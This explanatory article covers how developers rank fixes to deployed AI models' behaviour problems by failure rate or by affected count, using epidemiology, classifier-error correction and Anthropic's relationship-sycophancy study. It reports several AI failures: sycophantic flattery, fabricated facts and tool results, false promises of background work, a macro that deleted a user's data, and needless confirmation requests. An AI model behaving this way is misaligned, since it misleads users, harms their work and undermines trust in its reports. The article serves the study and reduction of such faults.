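# Ranking fixes to AI models by failure rate or by number of affected conversations

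## Failure rates, traffic and the number of people affected

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually knows of more faults in the model's behaviour than it can fix at once, so it has to choose an order. It can start with the fault that appears in the largest share of the conversations where it could arise, or with the fault that affects the most conversations overall. The two orders can differ because people ask a chatbot about some subjects millions of times a month and about others only rarely.

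A behaviour problem is a recurring way in which a model responds badly, such as flattering the user or giving false information. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes several from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one conversation, the assistant promised to keep working in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do this, and the user waited for hours. In another, the user's request left unclear whether to delete only certain cells of a spreadsheet. The assistant wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. The developer sorts conversations into domains, which are categories of use such as relationship advice or software development. Some problems occur in every domain and others mainly in one.

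### How developers find problems, and why they cannot fix them all

Most disappointed users do not complain. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, describes a large group of sessions that go badly enough to change what the user does but that the user never reports. Many of these users explain what went wrong in their next message to the chatbot. Arize reports second-hand that OpenAI got two to three times as much usable feedback by having a language model extract such remarks from the conversations of users who had opted in.

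Developers also test models before release, using prompts they write or pick from past failures. These tests suit rare and severe dangers, but developers can only test for problems someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that each new kind of problem needs a new evaluation, which takes time and labour. Test sets are also small. They hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

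The failure rate on hard prompts is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare the two for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the hard prompts and in about 0.11% of its replies to real users, a sixtyfold difference. It never failed on the extremism prompts, but it did fail in that category in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies to real users.

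Those production figures come from a third source, the conversations themselves. A developer can use a classifier, often itself a language model, to label conversations by domain or by whether a problem is present. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that groups conversations into topics without a predefined list. Sheahan instead had language models look for conversations in which the user grew more upset and judge whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour.

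The resulting list is long, and every entry on it takes work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how much work this can take. During limited internal use of a long-running model, the company found failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, and added monitoring and user controls before restoring limited access.

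A newer model does not clear the list either. Williams and colleagues tracked twenty problems, and between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the rate of needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 17.6 per 100,000 replies. Over the same step, the rate at which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 to 206.8. (Not all of this need come from the change of model, since the rates also drifted from week to week while a single model was in use.)

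### Rate, volume and affected count

The rate of a problem, or its prevalence, is the share of cases in a stated domain or population that show the problem. The volume is the number of cases in the domain over a stated period. Their product is the affected count, the expected number of cases that show the problem:

affected count = rate × volume

Epidemiologists do the same calculation for disease. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, multiplies the 24.8% rate of osteoporosis among American women aged 65 and older by the 28.3 million such women in 2017 to get about 7 million people. For men of that age, the rate is 5.6% and the count is about 1.3 million. Women have both the higher rate and the higher count, so ranking the two groups by either measure gives the same order.

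An invented pair of problems shows what happens when the measures disagree.

| | Rate | Conversations in the domain per month | Affected conversations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.5% | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Problem B | 20% | 200,000 | 40,000 |

B ranks first by failure rate, at 40 times A's rate. But A's domain gets 50 times the traffic of B's, so A affects 1.25 times as many conversations and ranks first by count.

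Both orders are valid because the rate and the count measure different things. Someone about to open a conversation in B's domain needs the rate to know their own risk, which is one in five, compared with one in 200 in A's domain. The size of the domain doesn't change that risk. The developer needs the count to know how much bad service its model gives in total.

Public health also uses both rates and counts. Oregon State University's chapter warns against comparing 1,000 flu cases in the small town of Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City, because the populations differ so much. But an official ordering vaccine needs those raw numbers, and *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a course text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists this kind of planning as one use for counts.

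Counts of affected conversations should cover the same period to be comparable. Setting B's 480,000 a year against A's 50,000 a month makes B look far worse, but B would affect only 40,000 a month.

Rates need a stated denominator, because changing the denominator can reverse the ranking. Suppose the two domains make up all of a product's traffic, 10.2 million conversations a month. Measured against that total, B's rate drops from 20% to 0.39%, while A's drops only from 0.5% to 0.49%. A now ranks first by rate as well as by count, because dividing two counts by the same number does not change their order. Rate and count can therefore produce different rankings only when each problem has its own denominator, as when a developer measures each one within its own domain.

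Williams and colleagues calculate all their production rates per reply, across a broad sample of ChatGPT traffic, so ranking their twenty problems by rate gives the same order as ranking them by count. For GPT-5.4, they found fabricated facts (claims that the model presented as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise) in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies, and unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7. These rates don't measure the risk within a particular domain. Very few of the replies can have concerned self-harm, so the 3.7 doesn't show how the model treats a person who raises the subject.

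### What counts as one case

Counting cases requires first deciding what a case is. According to the CDC, epidemiologists write a case definition before they collect and count cases. For a chatbot, this means choosing the unit to count, which may be a message, a conversation, a user, or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task through many steps of its own).

Counting by reply or by conversation can change whether a problem is found at all. In one of Sheahan's examples, an assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, instead of continuing, until the user told it to stop. Each reply was harmless by itself, so a classifier that reads one reply at a time might find no failure, while a reader of the whole conversation would find one. If the developer treated each offer as a failure, the same conversation would contain eight.

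Long-running agents make this even harder, since any single step may look harmless. OpenAI responded to its internal model's failures in part by monitoring the whole run.

A failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. Williams and colleagues labelled only the last reply in each sampled stretch of conversation, so their fabrication rate of 322.3 per 100,000, or 0.32%, is a rate per reply. If every reply carried that risk independently, about 3.2% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one fabrication, ten times the published figure. Two developers whose models behave alike can therefore publish very different rates for the same problem if one counts replies and the other counts conversations.

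### From conversations to users

The same step leads from conversations to people. Take problem A, with its rate of 0.5% per conversation, and a user who holds 20 conversations a month in A's domain. The chance that one conversation is free of the problem is 0.995. The chance that all 20 are free of it is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.905. So the chance of meeting the problem at least once is about 9.5%. In general, for a rate p and n conversations, it is

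1 − (1 − p)^n

A problem that affects one conversation in 200 would then affect nearly one user in ten each month. Both figures are correct but give quite different impressions, which is a good reason to publish them separately, as OpenAI has done for users and messages.

When n × p is small, the result is close to n × p (here 20 × 0.005, or 10%). The formula also gives the chance that a test will catch a rare failure. OpenAI says that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a sample of one million. Since n × p is again 0.1, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5%.

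The calculation rests on two assumptions: every conversation carries the same risk, and what happens in one has no bearing on the next. Real users break both. Someone who asks about the same subject in the same way every evening may meet the same fault every evening, while another user never comes near it. Jones and colleagues use a version of the formula that drops the first assumption and gives each query its own probability,

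1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and they report that much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the highest probabilities. Their interest is in whether a model will produce a dangerous output anywhere at all. For a count of affected people, unevenness between users matters more.

For problem A, if each user holds 20 conversations a month, the ten million conversations come from 500,000 users. All three rows below have the same expected number of affected conversations, 50,000.

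| How the risk falls on users | Users affected at least once | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces 0.5% per conversation | about 47,700 | 9.5% |
| 5% of users face 10%, the rest none | about 22,000 | 4.4% |
| 1% of users face 50%, the rest none | 5,000 | 1% |

In the last row, each affected user encounters the problem ten times a month on average. After a person's first bad conversation, further ones raise the number of affected conversations but not the number of affected people. The simple formula therefore overstates the number of people affected whenever risk differs between users or a few heavy users account for much of the traffic.

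When epidemiologists measure how many people had flu in a season, they count a person who caught it twice only once. When they add up the time people were under observation, 100 people followed for one month give the same total as one person followed for 100 months, according to Oregon State University's chapter. A total of affected conversations likewise doesn't show whether a failure affected many people or a few people repeatedly.

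This can change which problem ranks first. If people visit B's domain only once a month, its 40,000 affected conversations belong to 40,000 different users. A still affects more people, 47,700, if its risk is spread evenly across users, but B leads by a wide margin if A's cases cluster as in the second or third row. If B's visitors instead had 20 conversations a month each, there would be only 10,000 of them. Nearly all would encounter the problem (98.8% if they share the risk evenly), but that is still fewer than 10,000 people. To rank A and B by people affected, a developer has to know how conversations and failures are spread over users, which neither the failure rate nor the number of affected conversations shows.

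## Multiplying rate by traffic to rank problems

A developer that samples its traffic may not know how many conversations each domain receives in a month, but it can see what share of the sample falls into each one. Shares are enough to rank problems by count. If N is the number of conversations in the sample, s is a domain's share of them and r is the rate of the problem within that domain, then

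expected cases = N × s × r

N is the same for every domain, so the order depends only on s × r. If the sample is random, scaling the counts up to the whole month's traffic multiplies them all by the same number, so the order doesn't change.

The formula can also be turned round to ask how much traffic a small domain would need for its problem to come first. Take a large domain with share s₁ and rate r₁, and a small one with a higher rate r₂. The two have equal numbers of cases when the small domain's share is

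break-even share = s₁ × r₁ / r₂

Problem B's failure rate was 40 times problem A's, so B would affect as many conversations as A if its domain had one-fortieth of the traffic of A's. That is 250,000 conversations a month, or 2.45% of the product's total. B's domain gets 200,000, or 1.96%, so A still affects more conversations.

The break-even share is useful when traffic figures are rough, because a developer may be quite sure that a small domain's share is below 2.45% without having a good estimate of it.

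### Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance

Anthropic reasoned this way when it decided where to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the study behind the decision, which began with a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, about 6%, as conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. This category included only users asking what they themselves should do in their own lives, not those asking for facts or general opinions.

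The researchers sorted these conversations into nine domains and placed any conversation that touched on several under its main topic. Health and wellness made up 27% of the total, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. An automatic classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. (Such classifiers make mistakes, which carry over into both the rates and the shares.)

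Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

Spirituality ranks first by rate, but Anthropic chose to train on relationships, explaining that this domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

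Anthropic states the order but not the counts, which can be calculated from its percentages. Relationships had 37,657 × 0.12 × 0.25, or about 1,130 sycophantic conversations. All domains combined had 37,657 × 0.09, or about 3,390. Relationships therefore accounted for a third of the sycophantic conversations but only about an eighth of the traffic.

Spirituality would have needed about 7.9% of guidance conversations (12% × 25 / 38) to match the number of sycophantic conversations in relationships. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), which quotes from a fuller version of Anthropic's report, puts spirituality below 5% and gives relationships three times its traffic. A third of relationships' 12% is 4%, which would mean about 570 sycophantic conversations about spirituality, half as many as in relationships.

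| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Sycophancy rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | about 1,130 |
| Spirituality | about 4% | 38% | about 570 |
| Everything else | about 84% | about 5% | about 1,690 |
| All guidance | 100% | 9% | about 3,390 |

Rounding doesn't change the order of these two domains. The published percentages are whole numbers, so each could be off by up to half a point. Even if all the rounding went in spirituality's favour, the break-even share would only fall to 7.3%.

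Ranking by traffic alone would also have been a mistake, because it would have put health and wellness first. Health had 27% of the conversations, so it would have needed a sycophancy rate of 11.1% to match the number of sycophantic conversations about relationships. Anthropic found the most cases in relationships, so health's rate must have been lower. The Diff's *The secret demand map*, a guide for startup founders that draws on the study, gives a rate of 2.9%, which would make about 295 cases. That figure doesn't appear in the text of Anthropic's article and deserves some caution, but health's ranking below relationships doesn't depend on it.

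### What the 1,130 cases are

The filter for unique users removed about 361,000 conversations, presumably because they came from people who already had another conversation in the sample. If so, each remaining conversation comes from a different person, and the 1,130 is closer to a count of users than to a count of conversations.

This count can still miss users who met the problem, since a person whose sampled conversation went well may have had a sycophantic one the week before. If people come back more often for tarot readings than for relationship advice, spirituality would make up a larger share of a count of all conversations than it does here.

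Conversation length also matters because Anthropic's rates are per conversation. ThePrint reports that relationship conversations averaged 22 turns and parenting conversations fewer than seven.

If every turn carried the same independent risk of sycophancy, a 25% rate over 22 turns would mean a risk of about 1.3% per turn. A seven-turn conversation would then have an 8.8% chance of being sycophantic, close to the 9% average for all guidance. Real turns are not independent, but some of the gap between relationships and other domains may come from conversation length, and ranking by sycophantic replies instead of conversations could produce a different order.

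### The retraining and its results

After the researchers chose to focus on relationships, they looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and in 9% of those without.

They identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario. A separate instance of Claude then graded how well the responses followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

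The average rate for conversations with pushback is only 18%, so pushback couldn't explain the whole 25% even if users had pushed back in every relationship conversation. Either pushback affects Claude more when the subject is a relationship, or something else about these conversations raises the rate. Anthropic thinks it is harder for Claude to stay neutral when it faces pushback and also has only one side of the story.

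The researchers tested the new models on real guidance conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave each new model the first part of a conversation as though the model had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so this is a harder test than starting a new one.

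Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, another new model, was also less sycophantic there. Both models improved across all guidance domains combined, although the new scenarios were about relationships.

One user in the stress test wanted Claude to praise their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively. Mythos Preview declined and explained that it didn't have enough information to judge.

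Finding the new count would require a sample of ordinary conversations with Opus 4.7, sorted and graded in the same way as the first. Simply halving 1,130 would be a mistake, because the stress test used only conversations that had already gone wrong. A model's failure rate on hard material can be very different from its rate in ordinary use, as Williams and colleagues found for OpenAI's models.

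It is also unclear how much training on the relationship scenarios contributed to the improvement. Many things change between model generations, and Anthropic says it cannot make causal claims because it had no otherwise identical model trained without the scenarios.

### Many people at small risk

Epidemiologists faced the same question decades ago. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Geoffrey Rose (1985) pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely with the mother's age.

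| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30 to 39 | 21% | 36% | about 1.9 |
| 40 and over | 1% | 13% | about 14 |

Mothers aged 40 and over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30. But they had only 1% of all births, and would have needed 3.9% to account for as many cases as the youngest group. Screening only these older mothers could have found at most 13% of cases.

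Medical researchers used relative risk, which is one group's risk divided by another's, as their main measure of a cause's importance. Rose accepted that it may be the best measure of how strongly a cause acts on the people exposed to it, but argued that it doesn't measure importance for public health because it leaves out how many people are exposed. Ranking behaviour problems by their rates within domains similarly leaves out how many conversations each domain has.

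Epidemiologists have a measure that puts the two together. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would disappear if the group at higher risk had the same rate as everyone else:

attributable fraction = (overall rate − rate outside the group) / overall rate

Relationship conversations are 12% of the total and have a rate of 25%, so they contribute 3 percentage points to the overall rate of 9%. The other 88% of conversations contribute the remaining 6 points, so their rate is 6 / 88, or about 6.8%. The attributable fraction for relationships is therefore (9 − 6.8) / 9, or about 24%.

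The same result comes from a domain's share s and its relative risk R, here 25 / 6.8 or about 3.7:

attributable fraction = s(R − 1) / (1 + s(R − 1))

A fraction of 24% is about 820 conversations. This is fewer than the 1,130 sycophantic conversations found in relationships because about 310 would still be expected if relationship conversations had the 6.8% rate of the rest. For spirituality, with 4% of the traffic, the fraction is about 13%, so relationships still rank higher.

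The two measures can rank problems differently, though. Suppose problems A and B were the same fault in two domains. The overall rate would be 90,000 in 10.2 million, or 0.88%, and the rate outside B's domain would be 0.5%, so B's attributable fraction would be 43%. A's domain has the lower rate, so it would have no excess. B would therefore rank first by attributable fraction, although A has 10,000 more cases.

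A developer should choose between the measures based on what it thinks a fix can do. If a fix can at best lower the worst domain's failure rate to that of the others, the attributable fraction is the better guide. If a fix could remove most of the cases in whichever domain it targets, the count is better, because the fix can also remove cases that make up the ordinary background rate.

The attributable fraction also depends on the assumption that the domain causes the excess. If long conversations go wrong whatever their subject, part of the 820 would be due to conversation length instead.

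### Where one domain ends and the next begins

Ranking by count depends on how finely problems are divided, and more data won't fix this. Suppose problem A affects 50,000 conversations and problem B affects 40,000, so A ranks first. If someone splits A's domain into five topics of 2 million conversations each, all with the same 0.5% failure rate, each topic has 10,000 affected conversations. B now ranks first and A's topics take the next five places, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

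The same objection applies to Anthropic's order. Suppose its researchers had divided relationships into two equal domains, say romantic partners and everyone else, and had found a 25% rate in both. Each would have had 6% of the traffic and about 565 sycophantic conversations. Spirituality, with its 38% rate, would have needed 6% × 25 / 38, or 3.9%, of the traffic to match either one. It had about 4%, so it would have roughly tied with them. If relationships had been divided into three equal domains, spirituality would have ranked well ahead of each.

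Such a division is not far-fetched. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations, has one domain for family and friends and another for intimate relationships. The average failure rates of eight models were nearly the same in the two, at 57% and 56%. The benchmark also treats health, finance and law as a single domain, with a rate of 40%, where Anthropic has three. Neither scheme is wrong. (The benchmark's rates come from test scenarios rather than a sample of traffic, so they can't produce a ranking by count.)

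Even accounts of Anthropic's own study list different domains. The article's text includes ethics among the nine, but *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (Dogra, 2026) lists the domains from the study's chart, which include consumer questions and omit ethics.

Assigning each conversation to its main topic also shifts cases between domains. A user's question about whether to leave a job because of a partner's illness could fit under careers, relationships or health, but it counts toward only one.

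Ranking by rate has the same problem, because anyone can raise a rate by defining the domain more narrowly around the failures. If half of B's affected conversations came from one topic with 50,000 conversations a month, that topic would have a rate of 40%, twice B's. At the extreme, every conversation is its own domain and every rate is 0% or 100%. Narrow domains tend to rank high by rate, and broad ones by count.

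A and B together affect 90,000 conversations, however the developer divides up the problems. The division does change how many of those conversations are counted under each entry on the list, but this matters only because the developer treats each entry as one thing to fix.

### Grouping cases by cause or by fix

A natural remedy is to group the cases by cause. If a single fault causes the failures in all five of A's topics, they become one entry again, and A returns to first place with 50,000 cases. If one fault causes the failures in three of the topics and a different fault causes those in the other two, the entries have 30,000 and 20,000 cases, and B comes first. The order then depends on how the model works rather than on who drew up the categories.

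Anthropic's figures allow a partial test of this, with pushback as the cause. Weighted by traffic, just under 16% of guidance conversations contained pushback. The sycophancy rate was 18% with pushback and 9% without it, so those conversations contained about 27% of the sycophantic cases. Because the rate without pushback is half as high, half of these cases would presumably have occurred anyway, which makes the attributable fraction about 14%. On these figures, pushback accounts for fewer cases than the relationships domain does.

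Many conversations fall into both groups, however, which complicates the comparison. Suppose Claude gives way in one conversation only because the user pushed back and had also told a one-sided story. Removing either cause would have prevented the failure, so the case counts in full under both. Attributable fractions for several causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, so a developer can't treat them as shares of a total.

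It is also unclear how general a cause should be when grouping cases by cause. Anthropic suggests that Claude gives in under pressure because the company trains it to be helpful and empathetic. That training affects every domain, so grouping by it would put all 3,390 cases in a single group, with no other groups to rank it against.

The problem in spirituality conversations may have a narrower cause. According to ThePrint, Anthropic found that Claude, when asked for a tarot or astrology reading, sometimes acts as a fortune teller and goes along with the predictions the user would like to hear. Training Claude to resist a one-sided account of a family quarrel might not change that behavior at all. Both explanations could be correct, and choosing between them changes the list as much as the choice of domains did.

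Causes that act everywhere are also the hardest to find. Rose illustrated this with soft drinking water, a possible cause of heart disease. Within Scotland, researchers could see no relation between the softness of a town's water and its death rate, because all of Scotland's water is soft. They saw the relation only when they looked at the whole United Kingdom. Similarly, comparing domains can show why a model flatters people more about relationships than about health, but it can't reveal a cause that makes the model flatter people about everything. To find that cause, a developer has to compare models that were trained differently.

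Grouping by fix avoids some of this trouble because a fix is a definite piece of work, such as one set of training scenarios or one change to the model's instructions. Two topics belong together if the same fix would improve both, whether or not anyone understands why. Splitting A is legitimate if its five topics need five separate fixes. If each of those takes as much work as B's fix, the developer should start with B, because its fix covers 40,000 cases and each of A's covers 10,000.

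Nobody knows how widely a fix will help until someone has tried it. Anthropic built scenarios for relationships, and the new models improved across guidance as a whole. If the scenarios caused that improvement, they fixed a problem wider than relationships, and the count of 1,130 cases used to justify them was too low. Scenarios about tarot readings might also have helped more widely, in which case the count of 570 was too low as well, and comparing the two counts was a poor way to choose between the two sets of scenarios.

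Anthropic could settle this by training two copies of the same model, one on relationship scenarios and one on spirituality scenarios, and running both on the same conversations from all nine domains. Running a third copy without this training would show how much of the change came from the scenarios. This experiment takes far more work than multiplying two percentages, and few developers will do it for every pair of problems on their list.

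An easier check is to rank the problems twice, first with the narrowest domains proposed and then after merging every domain that one fix might plausibly reach. A problem that comes first both times can go to the top of the list without further argument about categories. Sycophancy in relationship guidance doesn't pass, because it ranks ahead of spirituality when relationships are one domain but loses that lead when the domain is split in half. Anthropic's choice therefore depended on assuming that one set of scenarios would work for romantic partners and for everyone else, which the counts alone can't establish. The assumption is reasonable, because in both kinds of conversation Claude hears only one person's side.

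## Estimating rates and traffic from imperfect data

The comparison of problems A and B assumed known rates and volumes, but a developer has to estimate both from a sample of conversations labeled by a classifier. Samples vary by chance and classifiers make mistakes, so every count has a margin of error. A ranking is reliable only if the gap between two counts is larger than that margin.

### Drawing the sample

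Suppose the developer draws 10,000 conversations at random from the month's 10.2 million and, for now, assume it labels them all correctly. It should find about 49 cases of A and 39 of B. Counts like these typically vary by about their square root from sample to sample. A 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, extends about twice that far on each side of the count.

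To rank A and B, the developer needs the interval for the difference between them. Here it runs from 9 more cases of B to 28 more cases of A, so the sample doesn't show which problem is larger. A sample of about 72,000 conversations would have an 80% chance of showing this.

A random sample also gives the developer little data on small domains. Only 196 of the 10,000 conversations come from B's domain, so B's estimated failure rate of 20% has a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points. If the developer instead draws 1,000 conversations from B's domain and 9,000 from A's, B's margin shrinks to 2.5 points, while A's grows only from 0.14 to 0.15.

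Because of this oversampling, the sample contains 245 cases in 10,000 conversations, or 2.45%, although the problems affect only 0.88% of real traffic. The developer therefore has to calculate each domain's rate separately and multiply it by that domain's real volume. This gives 50,000 cases for A, give or take 14,600, and 40,000 for B, give or take 5,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in A's estimate, which is based on 45 cases, so sampling B's domain even more heavily would barely reduce it.

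### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Few developers can have people read 72,000 conversations, so they use a classifier to label most of them. If the classifier is a language model, researchers call it a judge. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean conversations that it does not flag.

Take a problem with a true rate of 0.15%, which means 150 failures in 100,000 conversations, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 90%.

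| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged, of 150 | 135 | 135 |
| Clean conversations flagged, of 99,850 | about 999 | about 100 |
| Observed rate | 1.13% | 0.23% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |

A classifier that correctly labels 99% of clean conversations still overstates this problem more than sevenfold, because the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real failures. Better sensitivity wouldn't help much, since catching every failure would add only 15 flags.

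Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for screening tests in medicine. The observed rate is made up of real failures that the classifier catches and clean cases that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

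In the example, this is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.15%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper on imperfect judges, writes the same formula in terms of false positives. In this form, the numerator removes the flags expected by mistake, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed failures. The paper also notes that the judge must do better than random guessing.

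The correction is exact only if the developer knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the developer uses a specificity of 99% but the real value is 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.04% instead of 0.15%. If the real value is 98.9%, the corrected rate is 0.26%. If the real value is 99.2%, the formula gives a negative failure rate.

### How much checking by hand this takes

Developers estimate a classifier's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with those of people on a smaller set of conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Write r for the corrected rate, p for the observed rate among n classified conversations, s₁ for the sensitivity measured on m₁ known failures, and s₀ for the specificity measured on m₀ known clean conversations.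 Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + r² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

and the interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on each side.

With 100,000 classified conversations, 1,000 known clean ones and 100 known failures, the estimate in the example is 0.15%, plus or minus 0.70 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.85%. About 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Even 40,000 hand-labelled clean conversations would leave a margin of 0.13 points, nearly as large as the estimate.

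Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, of perhaps ten labels of each kind, to find out which kind of error contributes more uncertainty and where to add labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be adequate for a model's accuracy on a benchmark, but it is too wide to be useful for a fault that affects one conversation in 700.

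Having people check the flags deals with false positives using fewer labels. The classifier produces about 1,134 flags per 100,000 conversations. Reviewers who read all of them would find about 135 real failures and discard the rest, so the specificity would no longer matter. Dividing 135 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 150 failures per 100,000 conversations. If the developer measured the sensitivity on 100 known failures, the interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.12% to 0.18%. This takes some 1,200 labels in total, instead of 40,000.

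This still leaves the failures that the classifier misses. The known failures used to measure sensitivity are often the ones that were easiest to find, so the true sensitivity may be lower. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents handling transactions and had a sensitivity of about 20%. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the correction can't recover the failures in such a set because it only scales up the number of flags. For a judge of this kind that flags one case in ten, the paper estimates a true rate of 29% to 56%. That range is only a rough illustration, because the correction requires sensitivity and the flag rate to be in the same unit, and the paper measured sensitivity by patterns of failure and the flag rate by turns of conversation.

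The usual formulas also treat every conversation as independent. Twenty conversations from one user who keeps hitting the same fault give the developer less information than twenty from different users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a study of peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and many pairs came from reviews of the same scientific paper. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values of the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates formed the interval. A developer could resample whole users in the same way.

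### When the classifier is better in one domain than another

Ranking domains by raw flag counts can put them in the wrong order even if the classifier works equally well in all of them. At 99% specificity, a domain with 10 million conversations and no failures would produce 100,000 flags, while B's domain, with its 40,000 real failures, would produce 37,600.

Differences in the classifier's sensitivity can also reverse the order. Suppose A's failures are subtle and the classifier catches 70% of them, while B's are obvious and it catches 90%. With no false positives, A's 50,000 failures would produce 35,000 flags and B's 40,000 failures would produce 36,000.

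The Rogan–Gladen correction can itself reverse the ranking if the developer measures the classifier once and uses the result everywhere. Suppose the developer assumes 99% specificity for both domains, which is right for B, but A's is actually 99.1%. The corrected counts are then about 38,800 for A and 40,000 for B. The same 0.1-point error in B's domain would have changed B's count by only 180. Errors in specificity are multiplied by the number of clean conversations, so ranking by count tends to put the domains with the least certain counts at the top.

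Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

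The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), a measure of the judge's quality, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a smaller J magnifies the effect of any mismatch in error rates. Fiedler compared models, but the same algebra applies to domains.

Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A method called prediction-powered inference did better. It starts from the hand-labelled cases and uses the judge only to adjust them:

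estimate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

When the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology test, this method put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, another 2026 paper, also found it more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels, according to Fiedler. But Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the traffic. For a fault that occurs in 0.15% of conversations, a random labelled sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two failures, so relying on the human labels wouldn't help much.

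Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these values differ between groups. A close ranking may still be wrong even with these precautions. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's quality did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction gave the wrong model a confident lead.

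Classifiers also assign conversations to domains, so the volumes contain errors too. Suppose a classifier wrongly assigns 1% of A's conversations to B, raising B's apparent volume from 200,000 to 300,000. If the developer measures the failure rate on those 300,000 conversations, it gets 13.5%, or 40,500 failures, which is close to the true 40,000. But if it measures the 20% rate on a carefully chosen set of genuine B conversations and multiplies by 300,000, it gets 60,000, and B overtakes A. The developer should take the rate and the volume from the same labels, or correct the volume with the Rogan–Gladen formula before multiplying.

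### Forecasting rates before release

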